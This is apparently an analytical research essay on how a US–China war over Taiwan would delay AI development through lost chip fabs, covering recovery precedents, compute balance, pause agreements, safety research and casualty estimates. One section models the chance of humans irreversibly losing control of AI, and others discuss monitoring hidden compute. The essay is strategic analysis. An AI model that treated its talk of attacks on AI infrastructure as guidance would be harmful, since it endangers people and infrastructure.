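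The delay was short because the uranium survived. Iran had about 440 kilograms enriched to 60%, close to weapons grade, so it had already done most of the enrichment work. That is enough for about ten bombs after further enrichment. Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026) reports that Iran keeps most of it in cylinders the size of scuba tanks, which people could move without heavy equipment. *Defense Department intelligence report suggests U.S. strikes only set back Iran’s nuclear* (Price, Jalonick and colleagues, 2025) reported that the early leaked assessment found most of the centrifuges intact and at least some of the uranium still in existence. The assessment was wrong about the centrifuges but right about the uranium.

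AI model weights, like enriched uranium, store the results of an enormous industrial effort in something small, but the weights are much easier to copy and hide.

A second, longer war began in February 2026. After two months, the American estimate of how long it would take to build a nuclear weapon had not changed. American forces had concentrated on conventional military targets, and few important nuclear targets remained within reach of bombs. Slattery and colleagues concluded that a much longer delay might require destroying or removing the uranium itself.

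The attackers also knew less about the programme afterwards. Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025, and inspectors planned to visit it the next day, when the bombing began. As of November 2026 the IAEA still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Iran had let no inspectors back into any of the sites bombed in 2025. The Jerusalem Post's *Iran attempting to restore nuclear sites damaged in war* uses satellite pictures to describe repairs at two other sites, Parchin and Pickaxe Mountain, but none at Isfahan, Fordow or Natanz.

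Iran's intentions may have hardened too. In July 2026 American intelligence analysts thought continued strikes were unlikely to soften its negotiating position, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intelligence Says Military Action Unlikely to Change Iran’s Negotiating Position* (2026). By September, Al-Monitor's *Could Iran’s nuclear ambitions harden as war escalates?* (2026) suggested that the war might be strengthening Iran's case for building a weapon. If so, Iran could, like Iraq after the attack on Osirak, have less equipment but a stronger motive to build one.

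The best argument for a longer delay is that written designs may not be enough to make a bomb work if the scientists who understand the difficult steps are dead. David Albright, a former weapons inspector, told Slattery and colleagues that bombing cannot destroy knowledge but that "know-how certainly can be destroyed". Intelligence agencies can count centrifuges more easily than they can measure lost know-how, so their estimate of the delay might be too short.

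### How places recover after bombing

The best-known economic study of recovery over much longer periods is Donald Davis and David Weinstein's *Bones, Bombs, and Break Points* (2002), which examined 114 Japanese cities. American bombing had destroyed almost half the buildings in the 66 cities it targeted. Davis and Weinstein found that the cities that lost the most people and buildings grew faster afterwards, and that most returned to their old place in the distribution of city sizes within about 15 years. They later found that in the same cities, even particular manufacturing industries tended to return to where they had been.

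This is good news for reconstruction, but the study compares cities with each other, so it would miss a loss that set back the whole country. Japan's output per person didn't regain its prewar peak until the mid-1950s, and by then it would presumably have been much higher without the war.

Other research finds that recovery depends on what survives and who governs afterwards. Steven Brakman, Harry Garretsen and Marc Schramm found in 2004 that bombed West German cities returned to their earlier growth paths but East German ones did not. Edward Miguel and Gérard Roland found no lasting effect on poverty or population in the most heavily bombed parts of Vietnam, a much poorer country than Japan. Industries can also settle somewhere new. Germany's main airport was in Berlin before the Second World War, and Frankfurt took over when the country was divided. Stephen Redding, Daniel Sturm and Nikolaus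 Wolf found no sign that the hub moved back after reunification.

The airport study suggests that Taiwan might permanently lose its place in chipmaking. That would be a disaster for Taiwan, but it would delay AI only until the industry had grown up elsewhere. Fabian Waldinger's *Bombs, Brains, and Science* (2016) is more informative about how long that delay might last. It compares German university science departments that lost buildings to Allied bombs with departments that lost researchers to Nazi dismissals. Losing 10% of its researchers reduced a department's scientific output four times as much as losing 10% of its buildings. The dismissals continued to reduce output for decades, after the effect of the bombing had faded.

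### Which conditions for a long delay apply to chips

The campaign against German fuel worked because the bombers returned before crews could finish repairs, about once every two weeks at Leuna. A destroyed chip fab might take three or four years to replace, so one successful attack on it could halt production for as long as dozens of raids on a fuel plant. The German bearing industry survived partly because its sturdy machine tools could withstand a collapsing roof and be used again in another building. Chipmaking machines are far more delicate, as the 2021 fire at Renesas's plant showed, and they need clean rooms, which nobody can improvise in a warehouse.

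Preventing reconstruction would be much harder for China than destroying the original plants. Germany had to repair its factories within range of the bombers that had hit them. Replacements for Taiwan's fabs would be built largely in the United States, and China would have to attack the American mainland repeatedly to stop construction. If the war ended within months, most of the rebuilding would take place in peacetime.

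**A bottleneck with no substitute.** Chipmaking fits this description better than any of the industries above. German engineers could redesign a machine to use a different bearing, but no other machine can do an EUV machine's job at the same scale and precision. Fabs also normally run day and night, whereas much of German industry worked a single shift throughout the war and could make up losses by using idle machines. The main slack in chipmaking is that governments could prioritise AI chips over other chips, much as Germany shifted resources into its most urgent industries.

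The comparison with fuel overstates the immediate effect, though. Germany's tanks stopped soon after its fuel stocks ran out, but AI chips already installed would keep working for years.

The bottleneck is also far from any likely fighting over Taiwan. ASML assembles its EUV machines in the Netherlands, a NATO member, so China could destroy the machines in Taiwan and leave intact the company that replaces them. In Germany, the bombers repeatedly hit the fuel plants themselves. The closest equivalent would be a lasting loss of ASML or its main suppliers.

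**Loss of people.** The evidence suggests that losing skilled people can do more lasting harm than losing buildings. Germany had too few trained pilots for its aircraft, and its universities recovered from bombing but not from the loss of their best scientists. TSMC employs more than 80,000 people, so an attack on a few leaders could not remove its expertise, as Israel tried to do with Iran's. An invasion could, by trapping the workforce in Taiwan or scattering it. Evacuating a few thousand key staff could therefore shorten the delay to AI more than saving a plant would.

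The chip industry would have more money and allies to help it rebuild than Iraq, Iran or Germany had. Iraq and Iran rebuilt under sanctions or threat of attack, and Germany was losing a war on two fronts. The American, Japanese, South Korean and European governments would support the chip industry, as would the companies that paid for the AI boom. Their money could speed up most of the rebuilding, but it would do less for the supply of EUV machines. Past recoveries give some reason to expect chip output to return to its 2026 level at the faster end of the three-to-five-year range, if the engineers survive. They give much less reason to expect a quick return to the growth that AI companies had planned.

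**A political settlement.** Some of the longest delays came from political control after the fighting. The Allied occupation banned Japan from making aircraft until 1952. Japan had built about 28,000 in 1944, but the jet age had begun by the time the ban ended, and its manufacturers never regained their former position. Iraq's nuclear programme survived the loss of the Osirak reactor and ended under inspection. Iran's 2015 agreement with the United States and other powers extended the time it needed to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb from two or three months to about a year. That gain is at least as large as the delay American agencies attribute to the 2025 strikes, although it covers only the uranium and not the finished weapon. The agreement also let inspectors see what Iran was doing. The gain began to shrink after the United States left the agreement in 2018 and Iran stopped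 keeping to its limits.

Iraq and Japan accepted controls because they had lost. A war over Taiwan would be unlikely to defeat either the United States or China so badly that it had to accept foreign inspectors in its fabs and data centers. Both countries, and the others able to make advanced chips, would have to agree to any limits, and each could refuse.

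## What happens to AI development after the war

The delay from a war could shrink, hold steady or grow after the fighting ends. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* describes the first two possibilities for a company that stops its larger training runs and later resumes them. The company's AI may improve faster than normal until it is back where it would have been, or it may improve at the old rate, so that every later milestone arrives late by the same amount. After a war, AI might also improve more slowly than before because some investors, suppliers and researchers do not come back, and the delay would then grow every year.

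### Catch-up when chips return

Researchers would keep finding better methods while the fabs were closed. The delay formula already includes the methods that work on surviving chips, so catch-up would come from gains that have to wait for more chips. Some discoveries, like the transformer, help large models far more than small ones. If researchers made such a discovery during a chip shortage, much of its benefit would come only when training runs could grow again.

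Chip designs might also improve, since Nvidia's engineers could keep working while they waited for a fab. But even if a postwar wafer provided twice as much computing power as a prewar one, the stock of compute would be at most double what it would otherwise have been, a gain equal to about three and a half months of peacetime progress.

AI development catches up much more after an interruption if chips accumulate during it. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, calculated how much a lab could make up after a voluntary pause. The calculation uses the scenario in *Agreements Have a Clock*, also by Gan, where it takes 18 months to get from automated coding to AI that outperforms the best human experts. Compute quadruples each year, which by itself doubles the speed of research.

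If one unit is the research that compute contributes in the first year, the second year provides two units, and the whole stretch requires 1.83 units. (Better AI also speeds up research, but the speedup at each stage is the same whenever the lab reaches it.) A lab that pauses for the first year misses one unit, then resumes at second-year speed and needs only 11 months to complete all 1.83 units. It finishes in month 23, about five months later than it would have without the pause, although the first milestone after the pause arrives a year late.

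In general, if research capacity grows at a rate γ, a pause of δ months starting in month *z* moves a later milestone from month *t* to month *t*′, where

*e*<sup>γ*t*′</sup> = *e*<sup>γ*t*</sup> + *e*<sup>γ*z*</sup>(*e*<sup>γδ</sup> − 1).

A war would end this gain, because new chips would stop arriving or existing ones would be lost. The table applies Gan's equations to both cases, assuming that compute starts doubling every six months again as soon as research resumes.

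| Compute during a 12-month stop in research | Month in which the stretch ends | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps doubling every six months | 23 | 5 months |
| Stays constant | 30 | 12 months |
| Half destroyed | 34 | 16 months |
| Nine tenths destroyed | 45 | 27 months |

The last three delays are too short for a war that destroyed Taiwan's fabs, because compute could not grow rapidly again for years. But they show why experience with pauses is a poor basis for estimating how long a war would delay AI.

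There is little historical evidence of strong catch-up, even after a pause. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* reports a search through several hundred graphs of technological progress that found only one case, the land speed record, in which an outside event stopped progress and faster growth followed. Progress stopped in 1939 because of the Second World War and did not resume in earnest until 1963, when a jet-powered car broke the record. Progress was very fast for the next two years but did not quite bring the record back to its old trend.

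The car speed record could jump because armed forces had kept developing engines. AI depends on chips as those cars depended on engines, and a war over Taiwan would interrupt their production. On the other hand, few people had much to gain from a faster car, while governments and companies would have strong reasons to speed up AI. After a chip war, AI development would therefore probably catch up only partly, recovering months of a delay that had lasted years.

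### Who would have more compute

The United States would begin the recovery with a large stock of chips and a broken supply chain, while China would have a small stock and a domestic supply that might survive. The table shows how the balance could change over four years if neither country lost any data centers. It starts with the 38 million H100-equivalents in the world at the end of 2026, assigns 72% to the United States and 10% to China, and ignores chips that wear out.

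| Situation | United States (millions) | China (millions) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the war | 27 | 4 | 7 to 1 |
| Arizona replaces a fifth of Nvidia's 2026 output; Huawei's output stays level | 46 | 7 | 6 to 1 |
| No American production; Huawei's output stays level | 27 | 7 | 4 to 1 |
| Arizona replaces a fifth; Huawei's output doubles every year | 46 | 30 | 1.5 to 1 |
| No American production; Huawei's output doubles every year | 27 | 30 | 0.9 to 1 |

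*Superintelligence Strategy* warns that an invasion of Taiwan could reverse the West's advantage in chips and give China a decisive lead in AI. By these figures, a reversal would take four years of very fast growth in Chinese chip production and almost no American production. Huawei would have to grow that fast with too little memory and no new foreign lithography machines. A reversal would be easier if the United States lost many of its data centers.

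China would also lose the foreign chips it still uses. Nvidia had 34% of China's market for data center AI chips in the first half of 2026, ahead of Huawei's 28%, according to TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). Chinese chips together have passed half the market, but Nvidia's chips still dominate training of the most advanced models, according to Li's *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (2026).

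An amateur simulation in *Does the Taiwan invasion prevent mankind from obtaining the aligned ASI?* is much more pessimistic about the American position. In one version, the leading American and Chinese projects reach the same total compute about two years after Taiwan's industry is lost. But in the simulation, the Chinese project's compute grows fivefold a year throughout, as if the war had no effect on it.

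A smaller American lead could make both countries race harder. A country that is far ahead can slow down to test its AI and still finish first. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* puts the American lead at four to eight months. It estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American progress stopped, because much of China's progress comes from American models and methods. The United States could use that year to be cautious, but the year would shrink if the two countries had more equal compute.

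In the main example in *Agreements Have a Clock*, a rival six months behind needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that has stopped. With as much compute as the leader, the rival would need only 4.4 months, even if it learned nothing from the leader. Deterring it from secretly continuing development during a joint pause would then take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. At the paper's baseline monitoring cost, neither country would then agree to pause, though at half that cost they might.

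Nearly equal rivals need not race. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms face a common risk of disaster. The firms race forever if the risk is low, but not if it is high. Two exhausted governments might see the danger the same way. But hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain in the model, and governments would hide their AI projects well during a war.

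### A secret military race

A military AI race is the most likely outcome if the war ends without a clear winner, both governments conclude that AI will determine who wins the next one, and both can afford to compete. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* predicts "secret Manhattan Projects" and assassinations if leaders realize how important AGI is during the fighting.

This path would probably give the shortest delay. Governments could replace investors who had left, give AI projects priority for new chips and merge rival companies' projects. They would also bury or disperse their data centers, so another attack would set AI back less. Secrecy would slow development somewhat, because teams that cannot talk to each other repeat each other's mistakes.

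The race would also bring back the conditions for preventive war. Each government would know less about its rival's progress than it does now, and would have recent proof that the rival was willing to fight.

### A slow and divided recovery

A second path is possible only if governments have more urgent uses for their money, investors no longer expect AI to be profitable, and trade between the blocs stays restricted after the fighting.

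Each bloc would have to duplicate any steps of the chip supply chain it had lost, with smaller factories and fewer customers to share the cost. The chain runs from design software to the final assembly of AI systems, which *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) attributes to contract manufacturers such as Hon Hai and Wistron.

AI Impacts suggests that a halt in AI development could be self-reinforcing. New technologies attract money and talent through promises of future success. Investors who stop believing those promises leave quickly and can return quickly, but researchers who have changed careers are harder to win back. AI is also one of the main markets for advanced processors, so weaker demand for AI would slow the improvement of those chips.

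If compute grew by only 50% a year after the war instead of tripling, AI would fall another three and a half months behind each year, even if algorithms improved as fast as before. Over ten years, that would add nearly three years to the delay. Rivalry makes such a long slump less likely, because a government that saw its rival recovering would probably start spending again.

### An agreement to limit AI

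The third path is possible only if both governments fear another race more than restraint and can check on each other. The shock of the war might make them afraid enough. Within a year of the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline and signed a treaty that banned most nuclear tests. However, that crisis stopped short of war and left neither country with thousands of dead.

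The loss of fabs could make chip production easier to monitor. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, describes such monitoring as feasible even in peacetime. Most AI chips are made with versions of a single TSMC process, which probably only two or three plants support. A war might leave even fewer, and inspectors could be in place at each new plant before it started production.

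This advantage would fade as countries rebuilt. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that any scheme to control AI through its hardware depends on the concentration of advanced chipmaking, which China is already trying to end. After losing Taiwan's chip supply, other countries would have the same reason to want their own fabs. An agreement would be easiest to enforce if governments signed it before most of the new fabs opened.

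A war would make existing chips harder to monitor, even though it would make new ones easier to monitor. The draft treaty's commentary says that AI chips typically stay in use for only a few years, but owners retire them partly because better ones come out. In a shortage, they would keep old chips running. Governments would also scatter and hide chips during a war, and nobody could easily tell how many had survived in a ruined data center. AI Futures Project calls unmonitored chips "dark compute" and urges governments to start limiting it now.

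A chip shortage after the war could help an agreement to pause AI development last. *Agreements Have a Clock* argues that a joint pause weakens as compute grows, because a country that cheats needs less and less time to overtake the others. In the paper's example, a pause can hold for about 19 months if compute doubles every six months, but for only 11 if it doubles every three. If compute did not grow, the time available to respond to cheating would not shrink, so an agreement that worked at first could keep working at least until the fabs reopened.

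A war would destroy many AI chips, so fewer would sit idle under a postwar agreement to limit AI development, and progress would surge more slowly if that agreement failed. AI Futures Project compares compute that builds up unused under an agreement to "dry tinder" and has proposed "mutually assured compute destruction" as a safeguard.

Distrust would be the greatest obstacle to an agreement on AI after the war. IFP, an American policy institute, recommended in 2026 that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to prepare ways of verifying an agreement. A war would break off that dialogue, and postwar negotiators would have to finish the technical work with people they had just been fighting. Unless the two countries had made good progress on verification before the war, a race to develop AI seems more likely than an agreement.

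### Whether the time would make AI safer

A delay makes AI safer only if people use it to learn how to control AI. In Gan's scenario, the chance that humans irreversibly lose control of AI is 75% without any interruption. The table shows the chance if development halts for a year at the start, with compute held constant, and then continues as before.

| Safety research during the year | Chance of losing control |
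|---|---|
| None | 76% |
| Half the usual pace | 57% |
| The usual pace | 40% |
| About twice the usual pace | 15% |

The 75% and 40% are judgments by the AI Futures Project that Gan built into the model, and the first two rows follow from the same equations. The percentages are illustrative, but the pattern is plausible. A year without safety research slightly increases the danger, because people spend longer exposed to AI they do not fully understand. In the model, half of the usual learning needs no dedicated chips, so the second row could describe a war in which the armed forces took the safety researchers' chips but left the researchers at work.

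A voluntary pause would also leave more compute for safety research than a war would. With compute quadrupling each year, a lab that waited a year could then follow its original research schedule with an eighth of its compute instead of half, and use the rest for safety. After a war, the same schedule would still need half the lab's compute, or more if the lab had lost chips.

War would probably reduce safety research. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that racing diverts time and money from safety, encourages secrecy and makes cooperation between the United States and China much harder. These pressures would be stronger between countries at war. Some safety work would continue, since armed forces also need AI that follows orders, but they would have less reason to study dangers that appear only in much more capable systems.

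AI companies have already become less open, even without a war. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* notes that OpenAI published details of GPT-3's design and training data in 2020, and that Google published detailed research on how models improve with scale in 2022. It calls for a return to that level of openness. Wartime secrecy would reduce openness further and leave outside researchers with little to examine except already released models.

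Safety researchers might gain little from a delay even if they kept their funding. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets out this argument before criticizing the case for racing. Results from weaker models may not apply to stronger ones, and stronger models can themselves do safety research, so years spent with 2026 models might teach researchers less than a few months with their successors. But 2026 models can already do much of this research, and researchers have had little time to study each model before the next appeared. The first year or two of a delay would probably be more useful than the tenth.

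The timing of the war would also matter. AI Futures Project would prefer to slow down late, when progress is most dangerous and AI can help most with safety. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, similarly favours moving quickly to AGI and then pausing briefly. Gan finds that a year's pause does most good at the very start, unless later research is more productive and early knowledge also loses much of its value. In that case the best time to pause is about nine months in, though this lowers the risk by only three percentage points more than pausing at once. A war would not be timed to make the pause most useful, and if it came late in AI development, the halt could leave a dangerous AI in use while the people meant to monitor it were busy with the fighting.

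### What could make the setback last for decades

Closed fabs alone would be unlikely to delay AI for decades, because somebody would eventually reopen or replace them. A delay that long would require compute to stay near its postwar level for a very long time. If compute never grew again, a capability that was five years away before the war would take about 9 years with algorithms improving at their prewar pace, 19 at half that pace and 47 at a fifth of it.

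A lasting agreement could hold compute down for that long. AI Futures Project thinks international agreements could delay AI development by years and potentially decades. But better algorithms would steadily reduce the compute needed to reach a forbidden capability, so the limits would have to tighten. Barnett found that limits on compute would do little to slow algorithmic progress unless they were set at a tenth to a hundredth of the compute used to train the best models of 2025. Limits that low would restrict many of the chips that survived the war as well as new ones.

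Temporary limits can also become permanent. Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development* lists this among the ways Bostrom thinks a pause could go wrong, because humanity would lose the benefits of superintelligence. AI Impacts offers nuclear power as a precedent. American reactors were getting cheaper in the 1960s, until stricter safety rules helped reverse the trend, and construction costs have never returned to it. The comparison with AI is imperfect, because a country that built fewer reactors did not have to fear being dominated by a rival that built more.

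Without an agreement, the setback would last decades only if attackers kept destroying new fabs, or if the world lost ASML and its main suppliers along with the people who knew how to replace them. A nuclear war that wrecked industry across North America, Europe and East Asia could cause that loss. A war confined to Taiwan would leave several rich countries able to rebuild, and the long delay would end if even one of them did.

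## The human and economic cost of the war

Some events that could delay AI would hurt almost nobody, and others would kill hundreds of millions of people. A cyberattack on an AI company might cause no deaths. Even a missile that hit a data center might kill only a few people, because few people work in one. Limited sabotage therefore belongs in a separate category from war, unless it escalates.

A confrontation at sea could also end with few deaths. *If China Attacks Taiwan*, a German Marshall Fund study (Greitens, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), describes a "minor conflict" in which dozens of Chinese and Taiwanese service members die. In this scenario, China tries to quarantine Taiwan's main ports for several weeks, until American warships escort merchant vessels through.

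A full blockade could be much bloodier. *Lights Out?*, a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, used 26 war games to examine one, with experts playing the opposing commanders. The games produced thousands of casualties, and China and the United States lost hundreds of ships and aircraft, according to FlightGlobal. Mark Cancian, who led the study, said that a massive American airlift could keep the Taiwanese people alive, but that their economy would collapse.

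### A conventional war over Taiwan

The German Marshall Fund study also includes a major war scenario. China fires missiles at Taiwan and at American forces in Japan and Guam, then lands troops on Taiwan. It withdraws them after several months because Taiwanese and American attacks have cut off their supplies. The study describes its figures in different words for different countries, but news reports often repeat them as if they all meant the same thing.

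| Group | Figure | What the study calls it |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese troops | 100,000 | "Losing" personnel in the introduction, killed in action in the chapter on China's military |
| Taiwanese troops | 50,000 | Casualties |
| Taiwanese civilians | 50,000 | Casualties |
| American troops | 5,000 | Losses |
| American civilians | 1,000 | Losses |
| Japanese troops | 1,000 | Losses |
| Japanese civilians | 500 | Losses |

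Casualties normally include the wounded, and military casualties can also include prisoners and the missing. The Taipei Times described the American losses as casualties, although the study's figure seems to cover only deaths. The Chinese figure is the most ambiguous, but Joel Wuthnow, who wrote the military chapter, takes it to mean 100,000 dead, with several hundred thousand more wounded, captured or missing. Together, these losses would make up at least half of China's active-duty ground forces.

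If every figure in the table means deaths, the war kills 207,500 people. If the Taiwanese casualties include three wounded people for each death, the total falls to 132,500. If the Chinese figure also includes the wounded in that proportion, the total falls to 57,500. Wuthnow's reading is more specific, so the scenario probably implies 130,000 to 210,000 deaths.

These numbers were supplied as a starting point for a study of how a defeat would affect China. Nobody calculated them from a model of the fighting, and the study explicitly does not present them as a forecast.

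CSIS's war games calculate losses from the simulated fighting, using rules about how often missiles hit and how many ships and aircraft each side has. Cancian and Heginbotham's *The First Battle of the Next War* describes 24 games about a Chinese invasion of Taiwan in 2026. China failed to take the island in most of them. Asia Times' *Only pyrrhic victories in a Taiwan war* (2023) gives American losses of 6,960 people, including 3,200 killed, and 3,500 casualties among Taiwan's ground troops, about a third of them killed. China lost 52,000 ground troops. The CSIS report on the games counts 7,000 of these as casualties on land, a third of them killed, and 15,000 as lost at sea, half of them killed. Most of the other 30,000 were presumably captured.

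These figures imply about 14,000 deaths, or 7% to 11% of what the German Marshall Fund scenario implies. The games covered only about three weeks of fighting, and this total leaves out civilians, most sailors and all Chinese aircrew. In a later CSIS series, Taiwan suffered an average of 17,000 military casualties in conventional fighting, nearly five times its ground-force casualties in the earlier series.

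The American figures are harder to reconcile. The United States loses 3,200 people in three weeks in the CSIS games but only 5,000 in several months in the German Marshall Fund scenario. At the CSIS rate, American deaths would pass 10,000 in about ten weeks. Losses could slow if both sides used up their best missiles early and kept their remaining ships at a distance.

A war that did more damage to the chip industry could also kill many more people. None of these estimates covers a war that spreads to South Korea, where about half the population lives in and around Seoul, close to the North Korean border. They also leave out anything after the first ceasefire. Wuthnow thinks China would need two or three years to replace the ships and aircraft it would need for another landing, and that its leaders would be strongly tempted to try again. A second war could begin before the world had replaced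 the chip plants lost in the first.

### The economic loss

Bloomberg Economics published the most detailed recent estimate in February 2026. It put the first-year cost of a war between the United States and China over Taiwan at $10.6 trillion, or 9.6% of the world's gross domestic product (GDP). That would be a bigger shock than the 2007–09 financial crisis or the Covid-19 pandemic.

The model combines a shortage of chips, a collapse in trade and a financial panic. The table compares its assumptions and results for a war and a year-long blockade.

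| | Blockade | War |
|---|---|---|
| Output lost in advanced electronics | 60% | 75% outside China |
| Output lost in other industries that use chips | 30% | 65% outside China |
| Trade between the United States and China | 50% tariffs | Stops completely |
| Tariffs between China and American allies | 25% | 50% |
| Rise in financial uncertainty | 2 standard deviations | 5 standard deviations |
| World GDP | −5.3% | −9.6% |
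| Taiwan's GDP | −12.5% | −40% |
| China's GDP | −8.9% | −11% |
| US GDP | −3.2% | −6.6% |

Countries that stay out of the fighting could suffer as much as those that fight. In the war case, South Korea's GDP falls by 23%, the European Union's by 10.9% and India's by 8%. Japan, which might join the war, loses 14.7%.

The most important assumption is that manufacturers cannot replace missing chips. If a carmaker gets 65% fewer chips, it makes 65% fewer cars, however many engines and tyres it has in stock. The industries that use chips directly account for 5.3% of world output, or almost $6 trillion a year, and when they cut production, their suppliers lose business too. Stockpiles would reduce the losses, but the losses could be larger because a product may need one particular Taiwanese chip that nobody else makes. If all production in these industries stopped, the war would cost more than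 15% of world GDP.

Bloomberg Economics also assumes that the war lasts a year, although it considers a few months plausible. It leaves out nuclear weapons, attacks on the Chinese or American mainland, and a Chinese ban on critical mineral exports. Its model may underestimate the financial panic, because share prices now depend heavily on AI. A crash could halt much of the investment in AI chips and data centers, which is nearly 1% of world output.

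The results for individual countries are less certain than the global total. Bloomberg Economics' *Xi, Biden and the $10 Trillion Cost of War Over Taiwan*, published in January 2024, gave almost the same total. But it put the loss to China's GDP at 16.7%, according to USIP's *Costly Conflict*, compared with 11% in the new version. This may be partly because the new version assumes China keeps its own chips at home, which protects its factories and worsens the shortage elsewhere.

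**The cost of losing chips.** The loss of Taiwan's chips might account for $5 trillion, about half the first-year cost of a war. This rough estimate is based on the blockade case, which would cost about $5.9 trillion, or 5.3% of world GDP. Bloomberg Economics attributes most of that to the chip shortage and a smaller part to tariffs. The other half of the war's cost would come from lost trade, closed ports and financial panic, and from the further chip shortages they cause. The division is approximate because the model includes only the larger of the chip and trade shocks for each industry.

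Most of the delay to AI would come from losing the chip plants, so the half of the economic loss caused by the wider war would add little delay. The half caused by losing the plants could last longer, because they would take years to replace, whereas trade and financial markets might begin to recover soon after a ceasefire. If the chip loss began at $5 trillion a year and shrank evenly to nothing over five years, it would total $12.5 trillion, more than the whole war would cost in its first year. That total is probably too high, because many cars and appliances use older kinds of chips that companies elsewhere could supply sooner.

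**Lower estimates.** Rhodium Group's *The Global Economic Disruptions from a Taiwan Conflict* estimates that a blockade would put "well over two trillion dollars" of economic activity at risk. Rhodium says it did not estimate lost GDP, though other writers have quoted the figure as the cost of a conflict. The largest part is $1.6 trillion in yearly revenue at companies that rely on Taiwanese chips. Rhodium assumed that if TSMC supplies a third of an industry's chips, a third of that industry's revenue is at risk. It added $565 billion of Taiwan's other trade and $270 billion of Chinese trade that would lose its financing.

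Revenue overstates the loss in one way, because a company that sells fewer phones also buys fewer parts. But the estimate leaves out sanctions, fighting and the effects on other industries, so Rhodium Group treats it as a minimum. It is therefore consistent with Bloomberg Economics' figure for a blockade, which is more than twice as high. Sanctions alone could be expensive. Magnier's *Sanctions against China in case of Taiwan war could exact US$3 trillion* reports an estimate by the Atlantic Council and Rhodium Group for full sanctions by the G7 group of rich democracies.

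Raymond Greene, head of the American Institute in Taiwan (Washington's unofficial embassy), said in September 2026 that a conflict in the Taiwan Strait could cost the economy more than the Second World War did, according to Focus Taiwan's *Economic impact of Taiwan Strait conflict could exceed WWII's* (2026). This is more plausible in dollars than as a share of world output, because the world economy is now more than ten times as large as it was then.

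### Deaths from the economic shock

A recession can kill people in countries far from the war, mostly poor ones. In rich countries, deaths often fall during recessions. The economist Christopher Ruhm found in 2000 that when unemployment in an American state rose by one percentage point, its death rate fell by about 0.5%, partly because fewer people died in road accidents. Families in poor countries have much less to fall back on, so when their incomes drop, they may eat less or put off seeing a doctor. Their governments may also cut health spending.

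A Taiwan war would hurt these countries because China would buy fewer raw materials and might stop lending abroad. Rhodium Group expects the end of Chinese refinancing to hurt Sri Lanka, Pakistan and Laos most. According to research for the Duke Center for International Development, even a blockade would put the Democratic Republic of Congo, Zimbabwe and other commodity exporters at risk too. Shortages of medical devices and farm machinery could do further harm.

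No published study seems to estimate how many people would die this way, but research on earlier recessions allows a rough calculation. For *Aggregate Income Shocks and Infant Mortality in the Developing World* (2011), Sarah Baird, Jed Friedman and Norbert Schady examined 1.7 million births in 59 developing countries. When income per person fell by 1%, 0.24 to 0.40 more infants died per 1,000 births. Friedman and Schady later used a similar method to estimate that the financial crisis caused 28,000 to 50,000 extra infant deaths in sub-Saharan Africa in 2009.

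Low-income and lower-middle-income countries have roughly 90 million births a year. If a war cut their income per person by 3%, the 2011 result implies 65,000 to 108,000 extra infant deaths in a year. An 8% cut, the size Bloomberg Economics expects for India, implies 173,000 to 288,000. A conventional war might therefore kill as many infants in countries that took no part in it as soldiers and civilians around Taiwan.

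This calculation could be far off in either direction. Infant death rates have fallen a great deal since most of the births in the study, so the same loss of income might now cause fewer deaths. Droughts and epidemics both reduce income and kill infants directly, which makes the effect of income look larger than it is. But the calculation counts only infant deaths in a single year. A worldwide slump would also be worse than the local ones that make up much of the evidence, because every country would need loans and food aid at once.

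### How a Taiwan war could turn nuclear

CSIS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology adapted the earlier invasion game to study nuclear weapons. *Confronting Armageddon* (Cancian 2024) describes the results of 15 games, set in 2028, with 85 participants. Teams played the American, Chinese and Japanese military commanders, and each turn covered three and a half days. After each turn, teams could offer a ceasefire. They could also recommend using nuclear weapons. The organizers played the political leaders and approved every such request, but did not tell the players beforehand that they would.

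Teams used nuclear weapons to destroy targets in eight of the 15 games. That rate is not an estimate of the chance that a real war would turn nuclear, because the organizers wanted to see what happened after nuclear use and removed the politicians who might have refused it. Only about a quarter of the players on the Chinese teams were experts on China, and most of the China experts who took part thought that Chinese leaders would find it abhorrent to use nuclear weapons against people on Taiwan, whom they regard as compatriots.

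In seven of the eight games, China used nuclear weapons first, when its invasion was failing and its players feared that defeat could bring down the Communist Party. In the other, an American team used them first because it wrongly believed it was losing. Conventional attacks on the Chinese mainland never led a Chinese team to seriously consider a nuclear response. This is mildly reassuring about attacks on Chinese chip plants, but the American teams attacked ports, air bases and command posts, not the industry China's future in AI depends on. If leaders believed that losing the war also meant permanent inferiority in AI, they might be more willing to use nuclear weapons.

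The number of deaths depended mainly on the targets. Chinese teams usually attacked Taiwanese ground forces, with three large weapons to 35 small ones. These attacks killed 80,000 to 350,000 civilians and 6,000 to 38,000 soldiers, even though most of the weapons fell outside cities. The lower civilian figure includes a game in which a single small weapon hit the leadership bunker in Taipei. Cancian's team estimated civilian deaths by multiplying each explosion's lethal area by the average population density.

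An attack on an enemy's nuclear forces would be far worse. The American team that panicked launched more than a thousand warheads at Chinese nuclear targets. Cancian estimates at least 10 million immediate deaths in China and several times as many later, from radiation and other causes. China retaliated with its remaining missiles, causing several million American civilian casualties. The United States then accepted a Chinese enclave on Taiwan.

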